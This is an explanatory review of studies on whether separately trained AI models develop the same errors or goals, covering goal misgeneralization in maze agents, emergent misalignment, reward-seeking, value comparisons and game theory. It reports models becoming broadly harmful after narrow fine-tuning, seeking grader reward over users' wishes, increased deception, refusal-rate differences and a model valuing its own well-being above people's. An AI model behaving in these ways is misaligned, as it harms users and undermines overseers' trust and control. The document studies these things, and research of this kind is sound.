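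Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel was useful. They expected no misdirected goals this time, but the agents again split about evenly when offered a yellow line or a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. The choice of channel therefore explains the original result well but incompletely.

### How the surroundings decide which errors are common

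The agents trained on textured and plain backgrounds had the same network design, reward and learning algorithm. With textured backgrounds, most of them preferred the gem to the red line. With plain backgrounds, their preferences depended more on chance. Someone who trained agents only on textured backgrounds might have concluded that these networks naturally prefer color to shape, when the textures were part of the reason.

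A regularity in the environment can therefore lead separate training runs to the same error by making one of several equally rewarded solutions easier to find. Hubinger's argument that training favors simple proxies should account for this, because which proxy is simplest depends partly on the environment. Two companies that train on similar data could get the same wrong goal largely because of that data, rather than because of how neural networks work in general.

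In other maze experiments, by contrast, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than color did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes such as red crosses and blue rings. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. An X shape had the strongest influence and the color black the weakest.

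The agents' choices were also orderly, even though training had not required them to rank objects they had never pursued. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

Agents trained to pursue one shape often continued to value it after training on another. Features common to both goals became stronger and kept new preferences from forming. Reversing the order of the two goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young varied the training history rather than repeating each history with many seeds, so their results concern differences that a developer causes, perhaps unintentionally. For example, two companies could train models on the same tasks in different orders and get models with different values.

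### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare results. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another, Agent-2875, preferred purple lines but navigated worse than a random agent when both lines had a single pure color.

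With 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of an agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a strong preference like Agent-439's is not a measurement error, although searching enough agents on enough tests will always turn up some extreme scores. Agent-439 is an exception in its group, like the roughly 1% of British people who reported never having felt sexual attraction. When a motive is very common in a group, an ordinary sample may miss the few members who lack it.

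This is a practical difficulty for AI developers. A company that trains a large model only once probably gets a typical result, but has no other runs to compare it with.

### Earlier work and language models

Researchers had already seen something similar in language models. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that required noticing word order, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later found the same pattern in several areas of machine learning and called it underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine what a model should do in unfamiliar cases,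 so chance can determine what it does.

One might expect larger models to leave less to chance, since a model that predicted text perfectly would have to give the same probabilities as any other perfect model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked for this effect in models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. They compared the probabilities that two models gave to each possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

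*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the two models' probabilities for word *x*. If the models agree completely, *D* is zero. If one gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, *D* is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 training steps, they all gave every word almost the same probability. They then became much more alike as they learned which words are common. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they began to use the preceding words and quickly became less alike. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

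During the third phase, every model got better at predicting text while the models became less alike, so improvement on the training task doesn't guarantee that separate runs are approaching the same solution. By the end, the models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The trend with size suggests that chance may matter less in large models, but Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions of ordinary text, not goals. McCoy's BERT models also agreed closely on ordinary questions. Fehlauer's models were also small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, has more than 1,600 times as many weights as the largest of them.

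Reinforcement learning can also make runs diverge when the reward has no fixed standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used those ratings as its reward. All 60 runs started from the same trained model and used the same questions in the same order, though half used a different wording of the rating prompt. The runs ended with very different personas. One model behaved like a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and a third praised its own answer as a perfect exam essay. The model always identified itself as Qwen before this training, but some versions gave other names afterward, including "the Guardian Angel of China".

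Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings mean little. But the result weakens the argument that models must keep similar goals because they descend from the same original. Each run probably happened to reward some kind of answer early on, which made the model that gave the next ratings slightly more likely to rate that kind highly. A fixed outside reward would have pushed all 60 runs in a more similar direction.

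### Emergent misalignment across models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated exterminating humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behavior far outside it. They can apply the same fine-tuning to many models, so it is a good way to test whether different models develop the same fault.

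In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models, with two seeds for each. For comparison, they also fine-tuned every model on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

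Only two of the 12 models were significantly worse with both seeds after training on the insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lower than its secure counterpart by 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other, and Qwen3-235B by 1.02 and 1.21. Three more models showed a significant effect with only one seed. The effect tended to be greater in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

The seeds may have mattered less than this count suggests. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fell behind by 1.34 points with its first seed. This was not statistically significant, although it was larger than either figure for Qwen3-235B. Two seeds are also very few, since a model that becomes misaligned in 70% of runs would do so in both runs only 49% of the time.

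All five models that showed any effect also did worse with the second seed than with the first. If the seeds acted independently on each model, the same seed would be worse for all five only about one time in 16. Perhaps the second seed put the training examples in an order that was worse for every model, which would make part of the chance variation common to all of them. Five models aren't enough to be sure.

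Changing the data had a much larger effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same 240 sentences. Many of those sentences concern harm and safety, which are close to the subject of bad medical advice, so the agreement is less surprising. Still, an error that only a few models had after one kind of training appeared in every model after another, much as the textured backgrounds gave most of the maze agents the same preference.

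A shared error can also be easy to prevent. Models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Models trained on medical advice became misaligned earlier, and stopping in time always meant losing more than 10% of the skill.

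Changing how training proceeds may not help much either when the data strongly favor a bad result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and varied the schedule that sets the size of each training step. They hoped some schedules would produce a model that gave bad financial advice but otherwise behaved well. Among models that had learned the advice equally well, no schedule produced clearly better behavior. For that model and those data, training ordinarily seems to produce broad misbehavior.

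### Thirteen datasets and eight models

The largest comparison covers more behaviors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 fine-tuned versions, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterward, its shift is

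Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A model that goes from deceiving 50% of the time to 70% of the time has a shift of 0.4, because its deception rate rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because, given its unusual design, the fine-tuning method adjusted less of it than of the other models. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with size among the models tested, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects of insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

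These results allow a rough calculation of the shared fraction *S*, which wasn't possible for human values. Here there is a definite target, since developers would want fine-tuning to cause no shift toward misbehavior. The eight models' overall shifts have a mean of 0.228 and a variance of 0.024, so

*S* = 0.228²/(0.228² + 0.024) ≈ 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.84 for deception and 0.50 for flattery, so by this measure deception is the more systematic error. Deception increased substantially in every model except Qwen3.8, while flattery increased a lot in Ministral and hardly at all in three others.

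These values of *S* are probably higher than they would be for models in general. All eight models were fine-tuned on the same 13 datasets, so they were under the same pressure. Also, a model that rarely misbehaves before fine-tuning can't improve much, so most of the errors must go in the same direction. This is less of a problem for deception, because the models deceived in roughly half to 70% of cases before fine-tuning and so had room to improve.

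Models that become "misaligned" in the same experiment may behave quite differently, even when their overall scores are similar. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned versions with identical scores on the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of those pairs, the shift in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2. Because the researchers used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, they couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the model and how much from chance.

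### When varied training favors the same strategy

Experiments with many seeds can establish whether an error is common, but they don't explain which traits training will favor. Several researchers have tried to explain this using the mathematics of natural selection. In a common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above average. The answers are like competing organisms, and their scores correspond to fitness.

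*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to this process. In its simplest simulation, the reward depends only on an action's quality, but some actions also have an irrelevant trait. The trait becomes more common when it correlates positively with quality and rarer when it correlates negatively. If no action has the trait, training can't change its frequency, because its covariance with reward is zero. Models that learned from much the same text probably start with many of the same traits, so similar rewards have the same traits to act on.

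Selection can make a run fairly predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how fast the average reward *R* will rise with the equation

d*R*/d*t* = *κη* *σ*

where *σ* is the spread of the rewards among answers to the same question, and *κη* is a constant for the training method. When all the answers score the same, improvement stops. With the constant estimated from one run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This suggests that a model's starting behavior and its reward determine much of what it learns, though the equation predicts rewards rather than the motives behind them.

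Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of its intended task. Based on a toy model, the earlier *Physics of RL* hypothesized that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

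A simplified calculation illustrates the reason. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either by a trick that works only there or by a general strategy that works everywhere, and both earn the same reward. Let training have enough time to multiply the weight of a strategy by *e*¹⁰ if it reinforces that strategy throughout. With *N* equally common tasks, each trick gets only 1/*N* of that training, while the general strategy gets all of it. The general strategy therefore gains on each trick by a factor of

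*e*^(10(1 − 1/*N*))

If the trick starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy, that ratio doesn't change when there is only one task. With two tasks, the trick ends up about seven times as common. With ten tasks, the general strategy ends up about eight times as common as the trick. In *Physics of RL*, too, reward-seeking could win with enough variety, even if it was very rare at the start.

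Variety in training could therefore weaken proxies that work only in particular surroundings, as randomly placing a few coins did in CoinRun, while strengthening proxies that work everywhere. Two companies that train on different sets of tasks would probably produce models with different proxies specific to their tasks, but both models might seek reward. The models' remaining errors would then be more alike, even if there were fewer of them.

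The evidence from large models is mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in their data, their tasks and how much training they had, any of which could explain the different results. Repeating o3's training with several new random seeds would show whether chance could explain them too, but few companies would pay for the extra runs.

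## Comparisons of language models: which values are common and which belong to one model

Without repeated training runs of large models, researchers mostly compare models that already exist. These models differ in data, design, rewards and random seed all at once. Comparing them can show whether several models share a value or only one has it, but seldom why.

### Six models rewrite their own instructions

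A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model reads before a conversation. Developers usually write it, but in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models write their own. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. This loop normally ran for up to 20 versions. Each model did nine of the 54 runs, three with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better in whatever sense it chose.

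To identify the values the models had written down, Stroganov used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to split the first and last prompts of every run into single statements and pick out those that endorsed something as good. Keyword rules then sorted these statements into 21 groups. A value counted as universal if it appeared in at least five of the nine runs for each of the six models.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty passed. Helpfulness narrowly failed, because GPT-4o embraced it in only four runs. Other values belonged mainly to one model. The models also differed in how often they declared themselves finished:

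| Model | Values it stated in markedly more runs than any other model | Runs in which it declared itself finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Humility about what it knows | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | Care, collaboration, growth | 1 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Users' autonomy, craft | 4 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | Playfulness, safety | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | None | 2 of 9 |

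The five-run rule is a rough filter. If each model had an even chance of stating a value in each run, it would state that value in at least five of nine runs half the time, and all six models would do so one time in 64. With 21 groups of values, an average of about 0.33 would pass by chance, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why three passed. But a value that each model had a 60% chance of stating in each run would pass only about 16% of the time, so helpfulness may be as common as the three values that passed. In the runs with no assigned goal, words about helping appeared in 91% of prompts on average, compared with 63% for words about honesty.

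The count also depends on how a model phrases its values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never embraced safety as a value in its nine runs, but the Claude models did write safety into their prompts as a rule. The count therefore doesn't show that Sonnet cares less about safety than Grok.

The prompts differed far more in style than in the values they named. One of Sonnet's happiness runs ended with eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1 wrote prompts that gave it permission to be glad, to stop and to like how it works, and one of them reached 2,813 words. Gemini invented a series of characters, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each of which criticized the one before.

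Stroganov also measured how much the final prompts overlapped, by dividing the number of value themes two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and safety, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.59 between two runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of two different models. The gap is too large to be chance, but small enough that knowing which model wrote a prompt helps only a little in guessing its values.

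All nine runs of each model used the same trained network, so the study has only six cases, from four companies, for testing whether separately trained models share values. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without the rewriting loop, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The loop seems mostly to have brought out values the models had already learned in training.

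Writing down a value may also have little effect on behavior. In one run, GPT-4o went through 101 versions of its prompt and kept the common values throughout. Stroganov sampled 20 of GPT-4o's changes and had the model compare answers written under the old and new prompts, without telling it which was which. In all 20 cases, the model switched its choice to the other answer when their order was reversed, so it couldn't tell them apart.

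### Values inherited from a base model

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers make one by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The reward model is supposed to represent those people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it also keeps some preferences of the language model it came from.

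Researchers studied ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every possible one-word answer. They then compared the scores using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected.

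Both families also scored love and friendship above success, though the Gemma reward models did so more strongly. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama reward models.

The developers of the ten reward models had used different data, which might have explained the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 pairs of answers. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. That many pairs did not do the same for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favored communion more strongly than Gemma did. The researchers found the same difference between Llama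 and Gemma in the probabilities that the base models gave to the words before being trained as assistants.

The standard theory of training with rewards suggests why such a preference would last. If a model starts out giving answer *y* a probability *p*(*y*), and the training penalizes it for moving too far from where it began, the best it can do is

*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) *e*^*r*(*y*) / *Z*

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, scaled by how strongly training follows it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one model starts out twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and another twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love". If the reward triples the odds of "freedom", the first model will favor it by 3 to 2 and the second by 6 to 1. Both have moved the same way, but the second model's odds are still four times the first's, exactly as they were before.

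This resembles how cats inherited a broken sweet-receptor gene from a common ancestor. The reward models built on Llama likewise share a preference that their developers didn't choose and may not have noticed. Such a preference belongs to the family term *f*ⱼ in the earlier formula *d*ᵢⱼ = *b* + *f*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Some of the inheritance must come through data and methods rather than weights. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, and in all 21 pairings the Llama leaned more toward "freedom" and the Gemma more toward "love". A Llama with 70 billion weights isn't a copy of one with a billion, but Meta trained both in much the same way. The gap also tended to grow with size, so larger models don't necessarily lose these differences.

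The study shows that a preference nobody intended can survive later training. Preferring freedom over love is not an error, but a harmful preference might survive in the same way.

### Where developers' models part ways

Most AI companies have a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave, and its principles can conflict. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, working largely through a fellowship program at Anthropic, wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

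The researchers put these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 cases, or over 70%. In more than 70,000, some models favored a value that others opposed.

The larger number is compatible with most models agreeing most of the time, because twelve models make 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed only 2% of the time, and the pairs were independent, at least one pair would disagree in 74% of cases. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, but the calculation still shows how rare disagreement within each pair can produce frequent disagreement somewhere in the group. The requests were also deliberately hard, and the researchers mostly used Claude models to score the answers.

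Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional depth. Claude models refused requests up to seven times as often as other models. Models from the same company weren't much alike on some values, such as social equity. Every model refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming. Presumably every developer wants this, so a shared aim probably explains it better than a coincidence of training.

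In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from renewable energy against fossil fuels to cats against dogs. They showed a model a list of opinions that other AI agents supposedly held and asked which it supported. If *m* is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the model chose the first with probability

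*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *β* is the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is its own bias. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A model with *h* = 0.2 is indifferent when *m* = −0.2, so a 60 to 40 majority for the other side cancels its bias.

Across nine models, most pairs had positively correlated biases, so they tended to lean the same way on the same topics. The correlations were stronger between models in the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma, than between models from different developers. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the general agreement to overlapping training text and similar aims in later training. That seems likely, but they didn't test it by varying either one.

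They also found that a group of copies can settle on an opinion that the model would not otherwise choose. Groups of fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided always came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". When 90% of the copies started out preferring "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept that preference. Models working together may therefore agree because they are following one another, so researchers who want to know what training produced have to test each model alone.

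### Whether larger models come to want the same things

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the boldest claim about common values, which is that language models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable. Its researchers gave 23 models repeated choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. If outcome A has an average utility *μ*A with random variation *σ*A, and likewise for B, the model chooses A with probability

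*P*(A over B) = Φ[(*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)]

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If A's average is one unit higher and both variations are 1, the model will choose A about 76% of the time.

More capable models had more similar utilities, even across different developers. *Utility Engineering* hypothesizes that this comes from training on overlapping text. Part of the increase could also come from better measurement. Weaker models chose less decisively and more often had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Such noise makes any two models look less alike. If two models' real preferences correlated at 0.8, the measured correlation would be only 0.4 if half the variance in each model's measured utilities were noise, and 0.72 if a tenth were.

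A high overall similarity can also hide an important disagreement. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both give curing a disease a utility of 10 and saving a forest a utility of 8, but one gives AI control of a power grid a utility of 1 and the other gives it −1. Their similarity is 163/165, or 0.988, because the utilities they agree on are much larger than the ones they disagree on, even though a safety researcher would care most about the disagreement.

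Two later studies question how firm these preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices with no writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life, were less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

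Some of these shifts matter for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to compare preventing an AI from modifying itself with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the self-modification higher for six of the regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A test in only one setting could have found this worrying value or missed it.

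The settings also moved different models in the same direction. In a separate test that ranked 15 countries, all five models shifted toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when they had no writing task. If every study asks its questions the same way, some of the agreement between models could be a common reaction to how the questions are asked.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences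 met this condition at every step. The highest result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, and the lowest was 10.1%, for a base model.

That standard is strict, because one small dip makes the whole sequence fail. If the six steps were independent, a success rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of steps went the wrong way. The choices mostly followed the intended order, and when two versions of an outcome appeared side by side, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. So these models have preferences, but they are too imprecise to support exact rates of exchange.

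Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, the smallest model succeeded on 25.3% of sequences, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. With reasoning on, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. This is evidence against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that preferences become more coherent with scale, at least in this family. It doesn't refute the claim that different models' preferences become more alike, since two models could share incoherent preferences.

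### One inconsistent model, or several different ones

A model that gives different answers on different days can look as though its values differ from another model's when both are just inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency by asking one model the same question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they divided the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which Fehlauer and colleagues also used:

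Error = *D*(*y*, *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄*, *f*)

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives on one occasion, and *f̄* is a kind of average of those sets. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose a model is choosing between A and B, and the right answer is A. The model gives A a probability of 0.8 on one occasion and 0.2 on the next, so its average is 0.5 for each answer. The bias is 0.69, the variance is 0.22 and the total error is 0.92. Incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is about 0.24.

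The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. To check that longer reasoning wasn't just a sign of harder questions, the researchers divided each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were no more consistent, and perhaps less.

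Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Their conclusion is reasonable for long, difficult tasks, but it offers little evidence on whether different models would fail in the same way.

To see why, let *u*ᵢₖ be the part of model *i*'s error that changes from one occasion *k* to the next:

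*d*ᵢₖ = *b* + *e*ᵢ + *u*ᵢₖ

The average squared error over many models and occasions is *b*² + Var(*e*) + Var(*u*). Hägele and colleagues' variance corresponds to Var(*u*), and their bias combines the other two terms. Suppose Var(*u*) is 13 and the other two terms add up to 13, so that half the squared error is inconsistency. The models share all of the other half if *b*² is 13 and Var(*e*) is zero, and none of it if *b* is zero and Var(*e*) is 13. Measuring one model at a time gives an incoherence of 0.5 in both cases.

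The remedies differ too. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from one model shrank its errors by reducing the variance. Asking many separately trained models could remove *e*ᵢ, which asking the same model again can't, but neither method would remove *b*.

### A common value is not yet a common error

Most of the values these models share are ones their developers wanted. Companies train assistants to be honest, clear and helpful, so finding honesty in six models shows that similar training had similar results, but not that the models share a departure from the target. As with people's taste for sugar, the shared fraction *S* depends on the target as well as on how closely the models agree.

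*Utility Engineering* reports some preferences that developers presumably did not want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But these figures describe one model, and Trhlik and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that they would hold in other settings. The exchange rates are also very sensitive to small errors. The researchers modelled the utility of *N* lives in country *x* as *a* ln *N* + *b*ₓ. If *a* is 1 for two countries, a difference of 2.3 in *b*ₓ produces a tenfold exchange rate, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

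Politics is a better candidate for a common error. *Utility Engineering* compared models' preferences on 150 American policy proposals with those of simulated politicians, and most of the models clustered on the left. If developers want neutrality, most of these models err in the same direction. The correlations that De Marzo and colleagues found are consistent with a common error. But a forced choice between two policies is an odd test of neutrality, since a neutral person might refuse to choose.

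Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. They found that all five broke it together 5 to 13 times as often in cases where models disagreed strongly as in other cases. The models shared these failures, but many arose because the specification contradicted itself. For example, when a user asked for risky information with a possible research use, no model could follow both the instruction to assume good intentions and the safety rules.

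None of these studies establishes that models share a goal, because a goal has to guide what a model does. *Utility Engineering* did check whether models acted on their preferences in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. Stroganov searched for words about domination, deception and seeking power in the 134 prompts from runs with no assigned goal, and found no sign of a harmful aim, though a model with such an aim might not have written it down.

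To prove that models share a wrong goal, researchers would need to see models from several developers pursue the same unintended goal in tasks where it conflicts with their instructions. They would also need to rule out that the goal came from a shared base model or from training one model on another's answers. The experiments on emergent misalignment come closer in one respect, because they measured misbehavior against a clear target, but the researchers supplied the harmful training data themselves.

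## Why people with the same drives still compete, and what that suggests about AI models

Even if models from several developers had the same wrong goal, they wouldn't necessarily work together to achieve it. People often fight over respect because nearly everyone wants it. Whether a shared goal unites the people or models that hold it depends largely on whether it is indexical, meaning that it refers to its holder, as "my status" does.

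### Becoming village head and mending a bridge

Ana and Ben each want to be head of their village. Becoming head is worth 4 points, and campaigning subtracts 1. If only one of them campaigns, that person wins. Otherwise each has an even chance. If both hold back, they average 2 points each, and if both campaign, they average 1.

Now suppose that they want the village bridge mended instead. A mended bridge is worth 4 points to both of them, and one person can mend it. Each act of mending costs 1 point, and both of them count that as a loss, whoever does the work. In this table, Ana's points come first:

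| What Ana and Ben want | Neither acts | Only Ana acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants to be head | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both want the bridge mended | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Ana and Ben always get equal points from the bridge, so neither has any reason to deceive or obstruct the other over it. They conflict completely over who becomes head, since any increase in Ana's chances reduces Ben's. Their only common interest there is in not wasting effort on campaigns, and that is hard to act on because each gets 1 point more by campaigning, whatever the other does. So both campaign and end up with 1 point each instead of 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

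Hunger is indexical too, but it leaves more room for cooperation because people can increase the amount of food. If two people catch 2 fish each when they work alone and 6 in total when they work together, both can eat better, though they may argue over the extra 2. Nobody can increase the number of first places in a ranking, but people can compete in different rankings. A man who seeks status by racing pigeons doesn't compete with a man who seeks it by leading a church. People probably avoid a good deal of conflict because they seek status in different places.

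Mates are limited in much the same way as rank. If one man in a group of ten men and ten women has three wives, and no woman has more than one husband, at least two men have no wife. Robert Trivers's 1972 theory of parental investment, described in *Robert Trivers* (Vance and Shackelford, 2021), predicts that the sex that invests less in its young will compete harder for mates. In most mammals, males invest less, and they become rivals because they want the same thing.

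### Parents and children

Even a mother and her child disagree, though they share many genes. In 1974, Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning about relatedness to explain why.

A mother is related to each of her children by one half, while a child is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by one half. Suppose another month of nursing would add 0.1 to a child's expected number of offspring but subtract 0.15 from a future full sibling's. The mother's inclusive fitness would change by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.15, or −0.025, so selection favors mothers who stop nursing. The child's would change by 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.15, or +0.025, so selection favors children who demand more. In general, a mother does best to stop once the sibling's loss exceeds the child's gain, while the child does best to keep demanding milk until the loss is twice the gain. If the sibling will have a different father, the child does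 best to continue until the loss is four times the gain.

A girl who protests at being weaned may later wean her own children despite their protests, because her role has changed even though her genes haven't.

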